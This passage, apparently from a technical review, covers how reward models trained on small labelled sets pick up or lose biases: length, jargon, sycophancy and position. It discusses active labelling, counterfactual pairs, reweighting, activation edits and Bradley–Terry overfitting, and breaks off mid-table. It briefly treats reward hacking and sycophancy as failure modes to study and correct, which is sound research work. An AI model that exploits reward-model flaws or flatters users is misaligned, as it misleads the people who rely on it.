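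POLAR's set of 150,000 examples is small only compared with its pretraining data. It is about twice the size of the Skywork dataset on which Christian and colleagues trained their reward models from start to finish, so POLAR's results are weak evidence for what 1,000 examples can do.

How much human labels improve a reward model depends heavily on what annotators can consult. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested this by giving the same annotators three comparable batches of preference pairs and measuring how much each batch improved a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points. When they also had notes on the type of task and on what a good response should contain, their labels added 1.1 points. The full protocol added 3.2 points. It let annotators use search engines and language models, and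 required a web search for factual claims and a test run for code.

The researchers had first trained a reward model on each batch to check that the batches were comparable, and the results differed by up to 0.6 points. Human labelling alone does not guarantee a high-quality set, and the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is smaller than that difference, so their labels may have added nothing.

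Quality also mattered more than quantity at a larger scale. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Another common safeguard is to collect several judgements per item and take the majority. If annotators are right 75% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. Like averaging reward models, though, voting does not remove a preference that most annotators share, such as one for confident-sounding answers.

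### Spending labels where the model is weak

Random sampling uses most human labels on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. Xu and colleagues try to send people only the pairs that GPT-4o has probably mislabelled. They first have GPT-4o label a whole dataset and train a reward model on those labels. They then sort the pairs by how far the reward model scores the labelled winner above the loser. The label is usually right when this margin is large, but mistakes are common when it is small or negative, which means the reward model has failed to fit a label from its own training set.

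The method automatically reverses the labels of the pairs with the most negative margins, and people label the pairs next in order. The following round of training leaves out many of the doubtful machine labels and repeats each human label four times, and then the cycle starts again.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's own labels to 89.6% when humans labelled 6% of the 161,000 pairs. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labelled 7% of the 93,000 pairs. Compared with random selection, the gain per human label was about 16 times as large on the dialogue data and 5 times as large on summaries.

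How the human labels were used in training greatly affected accuracy. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on dialogue from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and filtering, accuracy reached only 75.8%. A few thousand correct labels had almost no effect when mixed, with equal weight, into a much larger number of machine labels, which supports giving human labels their own training stage.

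The headline figures need a caveat, though, because the "human" answers behind them came partly from a reward model. Xu and colleagues used existing datasets rather than new annotators. They trained a reward model on the complete human labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries), and treated the result as the correct answers. These altered labels were probably easier for another reward model to learn than raw human judgement. The reversals do seem to have removed some noise. According to a language-model judge, policies trained on the altered dialogue labels beat a baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the original labels.

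The selection rule has a more basic weakness when the bias is inherited, because it selects labels that the reward model fits poorly. Suppose GPT-4o favours long answers throughout. The reward model learns the same preference, so the mistaken labels end up among the pairs with large margins, which the method treats as correct. A rare pair in which GPT-4o rightly preferred the short answer looks like an error, and the method may reverse its label. People check a sample of the large-margin pairs, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch gross misunderstandings of the task.

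In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators verify a set of "gold" pairs, and the current reward model predicts the preferred output in each. The researchers then search a large unverified pool for similar pairs, retrieving more where the model is wrong or unsure. If the model gives the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieve eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieve 8(1 − p), rounded up, which comes to four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. Language models label the retrieved pairs using similar gold pairs as examples, and the reward model trains on the result. The researchers repeated this process eight times in the first stage and collected about a million pairs.

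A small human-labelled set can reveal a systematic error if it contains examples of that error. In a single-round test, labels from language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, and showing those models similar human-labelled pairs raised the gain to 1.0 points. Direct human checking improved the reward model by 2.3 points.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also measures bias directly with RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. In its hard condition, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. An earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 49.3% of the time in that condition, while the new model, built on the same base, did so 86.5% of the time. But the new model was trained on 26 million curated pairs, so the improvement does not show how much a small set of human labels could have corrected the old one.

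The same 26 million pairs produced a weaker reward model when the base was Qwen3 8B, which is the same size as the Llama base. This model scored 70.1% in the hard condition, where style is misleading. It was also less accurate than the Llama-based model when style was neutral, but misleading style lowered its accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the Llama-based model. Some of this greater sensitivity to style probably came from the base model, and training on a very large, carefully curated dataset did not remove it.

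## Labelled examples aimed at a known bias

Ordinary preference labels contain little evidence about any one bias, because the suspect feature usually goes together with real quality. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, and its developer collects 1,000 correctly labelled pairs to fix this. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the pairs, 800 labels fit "the better answer wins" and "the longer answer wins" equally well, and only the other 200 separate length from quality. If a scoring head starts with no weight on either feature and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, all 1,000 pairs initially push its weight on quality up, but 800 also push its weight on length up and only 200 push it down. The weight on length therefore rises at first, even though every label is correct.

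Real datasets are less lopsided. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer response won in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data still learned a strong link between length and score.

### How to label a counterfactual pair

The two answers in a counterfactual pair differ only in the suspect feature, so the right label is less obvious. A developer can ask people which answer they prefer, always mark the answer with the feature as worse, or record a tie.

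The choice of label determines the model's length bias after training. Let w be the extra score that a model gives the longer of two otherwise equal answers. Suppose w starts at 1.5, which gives the longer answer a 0.82 probability of being preferred. With a step size of 0.5, a label against the longer answer lowers w by 0.41, while a tie, treated as a target probability of 0.5, lowers it by 0.16. Once w reaches zero, a tie has no further effect, but a label against the longer answer still lowers w by 0.25, and the model starts to penalise length. With human votes, w settles at the value that matches how often people choose the longer answer, which is about −0.66 if they choose it in 34% of pairs.

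Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe a theoretical case for ties by Moya and colleagues (2026), who prove that in a log-linear model, preference optimisation learns spurious features even at the population level. More ordinary labels would not fix this. Adding tied pairs that differ only in spurious features provably reduces the problem without weakening what the model learns about the features that matter. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build such pairs automatically and which to build first. A tie is the wrong label when people do care about the feature, so a developer has to find out what people prefer before labelling a pair as tied.

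### Measuring five biases against human judgement

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used human votes to measure biases towards five features, and corrected them with labels that disfavour those features. The features were length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For example, when the question is about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure and the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

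GPT-4o made each pair by rewriting an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority.

They then calculated two numbers for each reward model. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher:

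$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0]$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the score of that version minus the score of the other, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - \mathbb{1}[\text{people prefer that version}]\,\big|$$

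Miscalibration should ideally be zero, while skew should match people's own rate. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models trained on the Skywork data preferred it in 60.1%. For the jargon version, the rates were 20.9% and 47.5%. For structure, the models' skew of 89.5% was already about the same as people's. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

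The training data contained only weak versions of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the response with jargon was the preferred one in 54.4% of the pairs where only one response used it. On the counterfactual pairs, the features' correlation averaged −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices.

The human judgments used as the benchmark vary in reliability. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on about 57% of the vagueness pairs but only about 16% of the length pairs, so the benchmark answer on length was often decided by a two-to-one vote. The vagueness judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was testing. They did the judging because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

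### Fine-tuning on machine-written pairs

The researchers measured the biases against human judgments but corrected them with examples edited by GPT-4o. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed the biased feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner as the preferred response. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each bias, added 250 ordinary examples for the structure and jargon biases, and fine-tuned each reward model for three passes through the data.

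Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, stayed roughly the same. Results differed widely between the five features, as shown here in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
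| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose for sycophancy and structure, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection, since the models' preference for sycophancy had been weaker than people's and their preference for structure about the same.

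The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to penalise each feature in general rather than to recognise when it is appropriate. The training pairs could hardly have taught more, because the feature appeared only in losing responses. If fine-tuning lowers a model's skew by d points without making it any better at telling in which pairs people prefer the feature, miscalibration should fall by d(1 − 2h), where h is the share of pairs in which people prefer it. This predicts a fall of 15.0 points for jargon, where the measured fall was 17.0, and 5.0 points for length, where it was 3.4. For structure, where h is about 0.9, it predicts a rise of about 8 points, and the measured rise was 4.7. These figures are rough, with only 100 pairs per feature, but they are consistent with a general penalty.

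Checking the hundred judged pairs per feature could have prevented the overcorrection, because they showed before any training that the models did not favour structure and sycophancy too strongly. When the researchers later trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, skew moved towards the human rate on all three. Jargon came closest, at just over 23% compared with 20.9% for people, while length was still at 45.2% compared with 33.7%. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9%.

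### Finding biases nobody has listed

A developer must name a bias before making counterfactual pairs for it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest candidate biases. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviours that might explain the difference in score.

A plausible description may be wrong, so He and colleagues tested each one on the reward model. Another language model added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The researchers then trained the explainer to prefer descriptions that passed both tests. For one reward model, the share that passed both rose to 48%, compared with 36% for descriptions from GPT-4o. More than half still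 failed at least one test, so a developer would have to test every new description.

The method produced six suspected biases from 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Some were familiar, such as padding. Others would be easy to miss when listing biases in advance, such as repeating the user's details back to them or adding a precise confidence range that makes an answer sound better calibrated.

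He and colleagues then added these behaviours to rejected responses, as in the earlier study, and fine-tuned three reward models. They also fine-tuned copies of the models on an equal amount of general preference data to measure how much of any gain comes from further training of any kind. The two benchmarks below test resistance to superficial cues.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench |
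|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | None | 70.2 | 62.6 |
| | General data | 74.8 | 65.1 |
| | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| | General data | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | None | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| | General data | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, general data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, it produced less than a third of the improvement for the two older models, so targeting clearly helped there. The newest model, which had already been trained on carefully curated data, gained little from either general or targeted data. In a before-and-after comparison without the general-data control, all of these gains would have appeared to come from the targeting.

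Language models also classified which behaviours were superficial. If they share a bias with the reward model, such as favouring polished prose, they may classify polish as real quality and leave it out of the training pairs.

### Reweighting labels that already exist

A developer can also counter a bias without new examples by changing how much each existing label counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this for their own reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They used the easy and hard conditions of RM-Bench. In the easy condition, the better answer has the more elaborate style, so a model that relies on style does well there and badly in the hard condition.

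They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and recorded how each version's errors varied. For each training pair they then calculated a susceptibility:

$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_j - L)$$

where φ is the loss on one part of the benchmark, ℓ is the loss on training pair j, and L is the average training loss. If the versions that do unusually well on pair j also tend to do well in the hard condition, χ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should reduce the hard-condition loss. The researchers solved for the set of weights that should raise the loss in the easy condition and lower it in the hard one, then retrained the reward model on the weighted data. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the winner and the loser.

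Accuracy in the hard condition rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy in the easy condition fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed. The gain in the hard condition was 36 points for chat but 0.3 for code.

The method had a severe side effect on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. In RM-Bench's easy condition, the reward model's accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favour of an answer more than twice as long. The method had treated these pairs as evidence for length bias, giving them an average weight of 0.27 and reversing 27% of them. Restoring their normal weight cut the drop from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain in the hard condition. Some pairs that seem to teach a bias therefore also teach something useful, so a developer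 who deletes them also loses that useful signal.

Setting separate targets for each type of task avoided nearly all of this damage, but hard-condition accuracy then rose by only 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each set of weights requires full retraining. The weights worked about as well for the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but for Llama 3.1 8B they improved hard-condition accuracy by only 2.8 points. For corrective fine-tuning, the approach may be most useful for finding which labels cause a bias.

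### Removing a direction from the model

Labelled examples can also show where a bias is located inside a reward model, so a developer can remove it without retraining. Fein and colleagues did this with contrasting examples. To locate length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct solution of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480.

They passed both kinds of text through the reward model and recorded the final list of numbers, h, that the scoring head reads. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction that stands for padding:

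$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{padded}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{padded}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{concise}} \rVert}$$

When the model scores a new text, the method measures how far h extends along p and subtracts that part before the scoring head reads it:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

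Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and a smaller α removes part of it. If the score is a weighted sum with weights w, the edit is equivalent to replacing w with $\mathbf{w} - \alpha(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})\mathbf{p}$. It therefore changes the same weights that fine-tuning a scoring head would, but only along one chosen direction.

The edit works only if p contains the bias and nothing else. For example, a model might have a weight of 1.0 on correctness and 1.5 on length. If p is purely length, the edit leaves weights of 1.0 and 0. If the examples also differed somewhat in correctness, so that p is (0.6, 0.8), the edit leaves −0.08 and 0.06, and the model no longer rewards correct answers.

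Fein and colleagues usually built directions from about 500 examples per dataset. For position bias, they needed several directions, one for each place in a list of options. The results for Skywork's reward model built on Qwen3 8B show which biases can be reduced.

| Bias | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Accuracy when the correct answer is padded | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
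| Position | Spread of accuracy across four positions (mathematics) | 7.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Accepts the user's wrong answer (BIG-bench) | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Sycophancy | Accepts the user's right answer (BIG-bench) | 57.0% | 16.8% |

The edit worked well on length and uncertainty biases, and accuracy on concise answers stayed at about 85%. It can also correct a bias in either direction. It reduced an older model's preference for long answers, and it reduced the penalty on long answers in several newer models that had been trained to avoid length bias. Labels that always count against a feature would have made that penalty worse. The edit reduced position bias less consistently. On mathematics questions, the spread fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 in the older model but did not improve in Skywork's model on Llama 3.1 8B.

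For sycophancy, the edit stopped the model from accepting wrong suggestions, but also from accepting right ones that would have corrected its own mistakes. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' internal numbers to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier for padding scored nearly 1 on four of the five models. The models seem to represent agreement in much the same way whether or not the user is right, which would explain why the edit removed both kinds.

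They also class sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as resistant. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from similar classifiers, which scored 0.66 to 0.85, rather than from a failed attempt to remove the bias.

Across all five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. Practical gains were also small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, removing length bias raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the older model, and the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

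Removing too much can also destroy useful information. In a test of whether reward models prefer confident wording when an answer is right, full removal raised the relevant correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama 3.1 8B model. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. A developer therefore needs some labelled examples to find the direction and others to choose α.

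### Editing features and neurons

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, looked for narrower targets than a single average direction. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 500 machine-written pairs with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and one in plain text, they found the features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. They set the top ten to zero and converted the result back into the model's internal numbers. Accuracy in RM-Bench's hard condition rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The method doesn't require training the reward model, but it needs a sparse autoencoder already trained for the same base model.

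Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons. They chose five features that a program can count, including length, exclamation marks and bold text, and found the neurons whose activity correlated most with each on 500 benchmark examples. They then set those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median values. In RM-Bench's hard condition, one reward model's score rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while the other's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

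Subtracting a small penalty for every character raised the same two models to 51.3% and 59.6% but lowered their accuracy in the easy condition. It still gave both models higher overall accuracy than the neuron edit did. The neuron edit looked better when Shinoda and colleagues used the edited reward models to choose training data for a Llama 3 policy. The edit raised the policy's win rate on a standard comparison for both reward models, whereas the character penalty lowered it.

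### When to edit and when to fine-tune

Editing is safer when a developer has few examples and the bias corresponds to something simple, such as length or hedging. An average over a few hundred texts has little capacity to memorise any of them, whereas even light fine-tuning adjusts many weights. Editing also leaves the original model intact, so the developer can weaken or undo the edit if a test reveals damage.

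Editing a reward model cannot give it an ability it lacks. In Fein and colleagues' study, the older model preferred padded correct answers to wrong ones 83.7% of the time before editing and 46.6% of the time afterwards, slightly worse than guessing. It had seemed skilled at mathematics because it preferred longer answers. Once the edit removed that preference, only further training could have taught it to recognise a correct answer.

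A fixed edit also cannot help when the same feature is good in one context and bad in another. Fully removing a feature's effect is meant to make the reward model indifferent to it, as a tie label does, but people were not indifferent to jargon or lists. For sycophancy, the model has to learn to reward agreement when the user is right and penalise it when the user is wrong. This requires fine-tuning on labelled examples of both, because a set with only mistaken users would teach the model to penalise agreement itself.

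## How a small set causes overfitting and new biases

Fine-tuning can teach a reward model distinctions that an edit cannot, but a small labelled set can also introduce new errors. The model may become far too confident, or treat a quirk of the set as a sign of quality. It may pick up a bias from the labels or the sampled answers, or overcorrect and penalise what it used to overrate. These failures have different causes, and a test that catches one can miss another.

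### Score gaps without a limit

If Δ is the gap between the score of the chosen output and that of the rejected one, the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

The derivative is negative for every finite gap, so widening a gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It never reaches zero, and Lambert notes that the scores have no bounds.

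Disagreement between labels can stop the score gap from growing. If 100 people compare the same two outputs and 73 choose A, the total loss is lowest when A scores log(73/27), or about 0.99, above B. Widening the gap further adds more loss on the 27 labels for B than it removes on the 73 for A. The human-labelled datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) average between 3.5 and 7.6 annotations per item, which gives some protection. If four annotators split three to one, the best gap is about 1.1, but if all four agree, the gap has no limit, just as with a single label.

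A network with thousands of internal features can often rank a few thousand pairs exactly as labelled. Once it does, doubling the weights of the scoring head doubles the gap between the two scores in each pair and lowers the loss on every pair. No finite set of weights then minimises the loss, so the gaps keep growing until the developer stops training.

A wrong label has the same effect, and its initial push is stronger. Suppose a pretrained reward model correctly scores A 3 points above B, but an annotator mistakenly marks B as better. The gap for the labelled winner is −3, where the derivative has a size of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair with a gap of 3. The mistaken label therefore pushes the scores about 20 times as hard. In a large set, other pairs with similar features counteract this push, but a small set may contain none.

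*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three outputs whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. If human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, there is a 0.27 probability that the single comparison favours the third output over the first. In that case, the loss is lowest when the third output scores infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained hard enough against those scores produces only the third.

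They also prove that the danger does not disappear as the dataset grows. For any number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three outputs where fully minimising the training loss has at least a 9% chance of making the loss on new data arbitrarily large. The 9% comes from pairs rare enough to appear about once per dataset on average. Such a pair appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets, and its label is wrong 27% of the time, so about 10% of datasets contain the pair only once and with the wrong label.

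The same paper explains why light training avoids the problem. If all outputs start with equal scores, one step of gradient descent moves each score in proportion to the output's wins minus its losses. In the example, the first output wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses its only comparison with the third, which leaves it with about 461 net wins. The third output has one. The first output is therefore still far ahead after one step, and its loss to the third can overturn the ranking only if training continues.

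### How many passes through the data

The evidence on repeated passes through the training data, or epochs, is mixed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that training for several epochs quickly overfitted the reward model and clearly worsened its loss on held-out data. Zhu and colleagues saw overfitting begin after one or two epochs in reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. *Command A* (2025), on a language model from the company Cohere, reports that performance collapsed when reward models were trained on the same data a second time. *RLBFF* (2025) still limits its Bradley–Terry models to one epoch for this reason.

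Other results suggest that training for more than one epoch is not always harmful. Malik and colleagues varied the number of epochs when training their own reward models, and eight of their best 18 were trained for two epochs. Policies trained against such models did not generally do worse. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall significantly even after five epochs.

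Part of the conflict may arise because accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap between the two scores. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly and the gap is 1 in every pair, whether ranked correctly or not. Its average loss is 0.56. If further training triples all the gaps, accuracy is still 75%, but the loss rises to 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every output the same score.

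The size of the gaps also affects policy training. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by λ, so tripling every gap has the same effect as cutting λ to a third. Unless developers rescale the rewards or adjust λ, they optimise the policy much harder than intended against a reward model that is no more accurate.

None of these comparisons shows how many epochs are safe when fine-tuning a pretrained reward model on a few thousand labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses one epoch, citing the small size of preference datasets relative to the model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses five epochs on preferences for 1,000 instructions, but its reward models have only 70 million and 160 million parameters. The safest course is to measure the loss on held-out pairs during training and stop when it begins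 to rise.

Random mistakes do less harm in a large dataset. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free answers. The reward models still improved with size along the same kind of curve as without noise, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts this curve for noisy labels only when comparisons are plentiful, and the researchers suggest that the noise needs extra samples to average out. A set of a few thousand labels may be too small for that.

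Recording how strongly annotators prefer an output can limit the damage from labelling mistakes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares multiplying the loss by this strength rating with subtracting the rating from the gap between the two outputs' scores before calculating the loss. For a pair with a gap of 3 and a rating of 3, multiplying gives a loss of 0.15. Subtracting gives 0.69, the same loss as an unadjusted pair with no gap, so training widens a gap that was already correct. The paper predicts that multiplying will be more robust to annotation errors, presumably because people make more mistakes on close pairs, which then count least. Neither method limits how large the gaps can grow, but softened labels do. *Command A* uses a target of 0.999 instead of 1 for its most reliable pairs, so their loss is lowest at a gap of about 6.9.

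### Sets that cover too little

Correct labels can also mislead a reward model if the examples are too alike. For example, an emotion classifier might be fine-tuned on recordings of one actor, whose voice averages 250 hertz when the actor is happy and 180 when sad. Because pitch separates the two emotions in these recordings, the classifier can learn that a high voice is a happy one. A second speaker who normally speaks at 250 hertz would then get a high happiness score in any mood. Testing the classifier on held-out recordings of the first actor would not reveal the mistake. The RRPO dataset has this limitation, since all its recordings come from one speaker.

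Restricting the set to one language or one group of annotators causes the same problem. If all the annotators share a convention about politeness, for instance, the labels contain no evidence that the convention is local, so the model cannot distinguish the annotators' preferences from what makes an answer good.

In a small set, an irrelevant feature can look meaningful by chance. If a feature is unrelated to quality and differs between the two outputs in only ten pairs, there is a 2 in 1,024 chance that it goes with the winner in all ten or with the loser in all ten. Among 4,096 independent features like this, about eight would look like perfect predictors. This figure is only illustrative, because the internal features of a real network are not independent and are not just present or absent. But a larger network has more features that can match the labels by chance, while the number of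 labels that could contradict them stays the same.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet point out that a misleading surface cue can predict the preferred response across the whole source of the training data, not just by coincidence in the sample. The developer then needs examples from a source where the cue fails.

Malik and colleagues found signs of this in language models. When they trained a reward model on Skywork data alone and then used it to train a policy on prompts from a different collection, Tulu, the policy did significantly worse on standard benchmarks. Training on Skywork data made reward models better at recognising safe and on-topic answers, while training on Tulu data made them better at recognising factual ones. Combining the two gave the best average on every base model. An annotation budget may therefore be better spent on two modest sources than on one larger source.

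### Biased labels

Wider coverage does not help if annotators make the same mistake everywhere. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that many human errors are of this kind. Their example is the Linda problem, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every bank teller active in the movement is also a bank teller.

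Horter and colleagues reduce the influence of suspect labels by multiplying the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability factor:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The constant θ sets the level of suspicion at which a label starts to lose influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. β is near 1 for a trusted label and near 0 for a suspect one. When the gap is zero, a label with β = 0.1 pushes the scores a tenth as hard as one with β = 1.

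The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions, one with only 205 items, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The resulting models chose biased answers less often than models trained without the adjustment. But the language model sometimes misjudged the direction of a bias, so they used 20 annotated examples per type of bias to detect and reverse these errors. Without that check, the method could have given the biased labels more weight.

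A controlled experiment by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, shows how few biased labels it takes to bias a pretrained reward model. They wrote descriptions of 200 people and asked which of two jobs suited each person better. At least 90% of the workers in one job were women, and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's, which gave 400 preference pairs. A recommendation that ignores the name matches the gender stereotype for exactly one of the two versions, so unbiased recommendations would match the stereotype 50% of the time.

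A language model supplied the original labels, and 52% to 58% of them matched the stereotype. Gaebler and colleagues then reversed each label that didn't match with probability q, raising q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At q = 0.2, 62% to 66% of the labels should match the stereotype, and at q = 1 all of them do.

For each value of q, they fine-tuned five existing reward models on the 400 pairs for three epochs. The models ranged from the small DeBERTa model to one with 27 billion parameters, and three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The researchers then used each fine-tuned reward model to choose between candidate answers for 1,000 new people, again with both names, and trained a policy to imitate the chosen answers.

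The policies recommended stereotyped jobs substantially more often as q rose. They also became more likely to recommend films based on the gender of the viewer's name, although the 400 pairs did not mention films. The reward models had evidently learned something broader than which names go with which jobs. Earlier training on millions of curated pairs did not prevent this in the Skywork models.

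Gaebler and colleagues compared these reward models with one whose score is a weighted sum of 89 written criteria. One criterion measures whether an answer treats people differently because of their gender, but none records which gender benefits, so the model can do little to favour the stereotype. Its policies barely changed as q rose. The comparison somewhat favours the criteria, because the developers fitted their weights to 200 of the biased pairs together with unbiased rankings from other tasks, whereas the neural reward models were trained on all 400 biased pairs and nothing else.

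The experiment shows that a small set can introduce bias, but it does not estimate how biased real sets are, because the injected bias always pointed the same way and no ordinary pairs diluted it. However, a corrective set drawn from one narrow task comes close to these conditions. Mixing in varied pairs from other tasks may reduce the risk.

### Honest labels on biased samples

A reward model can learn a bias even when annotators judge every pair correctly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies cases where the better answers in a sample also tend to have an unrelated feature, such as a mention of a particular brand. People choose those answers for their quality, but a preference label does not record the reason, so the reward model learns to favour the feature as well. Policy training then makes the feature more common.

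This is a particular risk for corrective fine-tuning if all the answers come from one policy, because that policy's tendencies determine which features correlate with quality. Sampling answers from several models weakens these correlations. If the developer knows which feature to target, adding pairs in which the better answer lacks it also helps.

### Overcorrection on length

A developer who does know about a bias can overcorrect for it. Fein and colleagues found a likely case of this using school mathematics problems. Each reward model had to choose between an incorrect solution of ordinary length and a correct one that was either concise or padded. Padding did not change the answer, so it should not have changed the model's choice.

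| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
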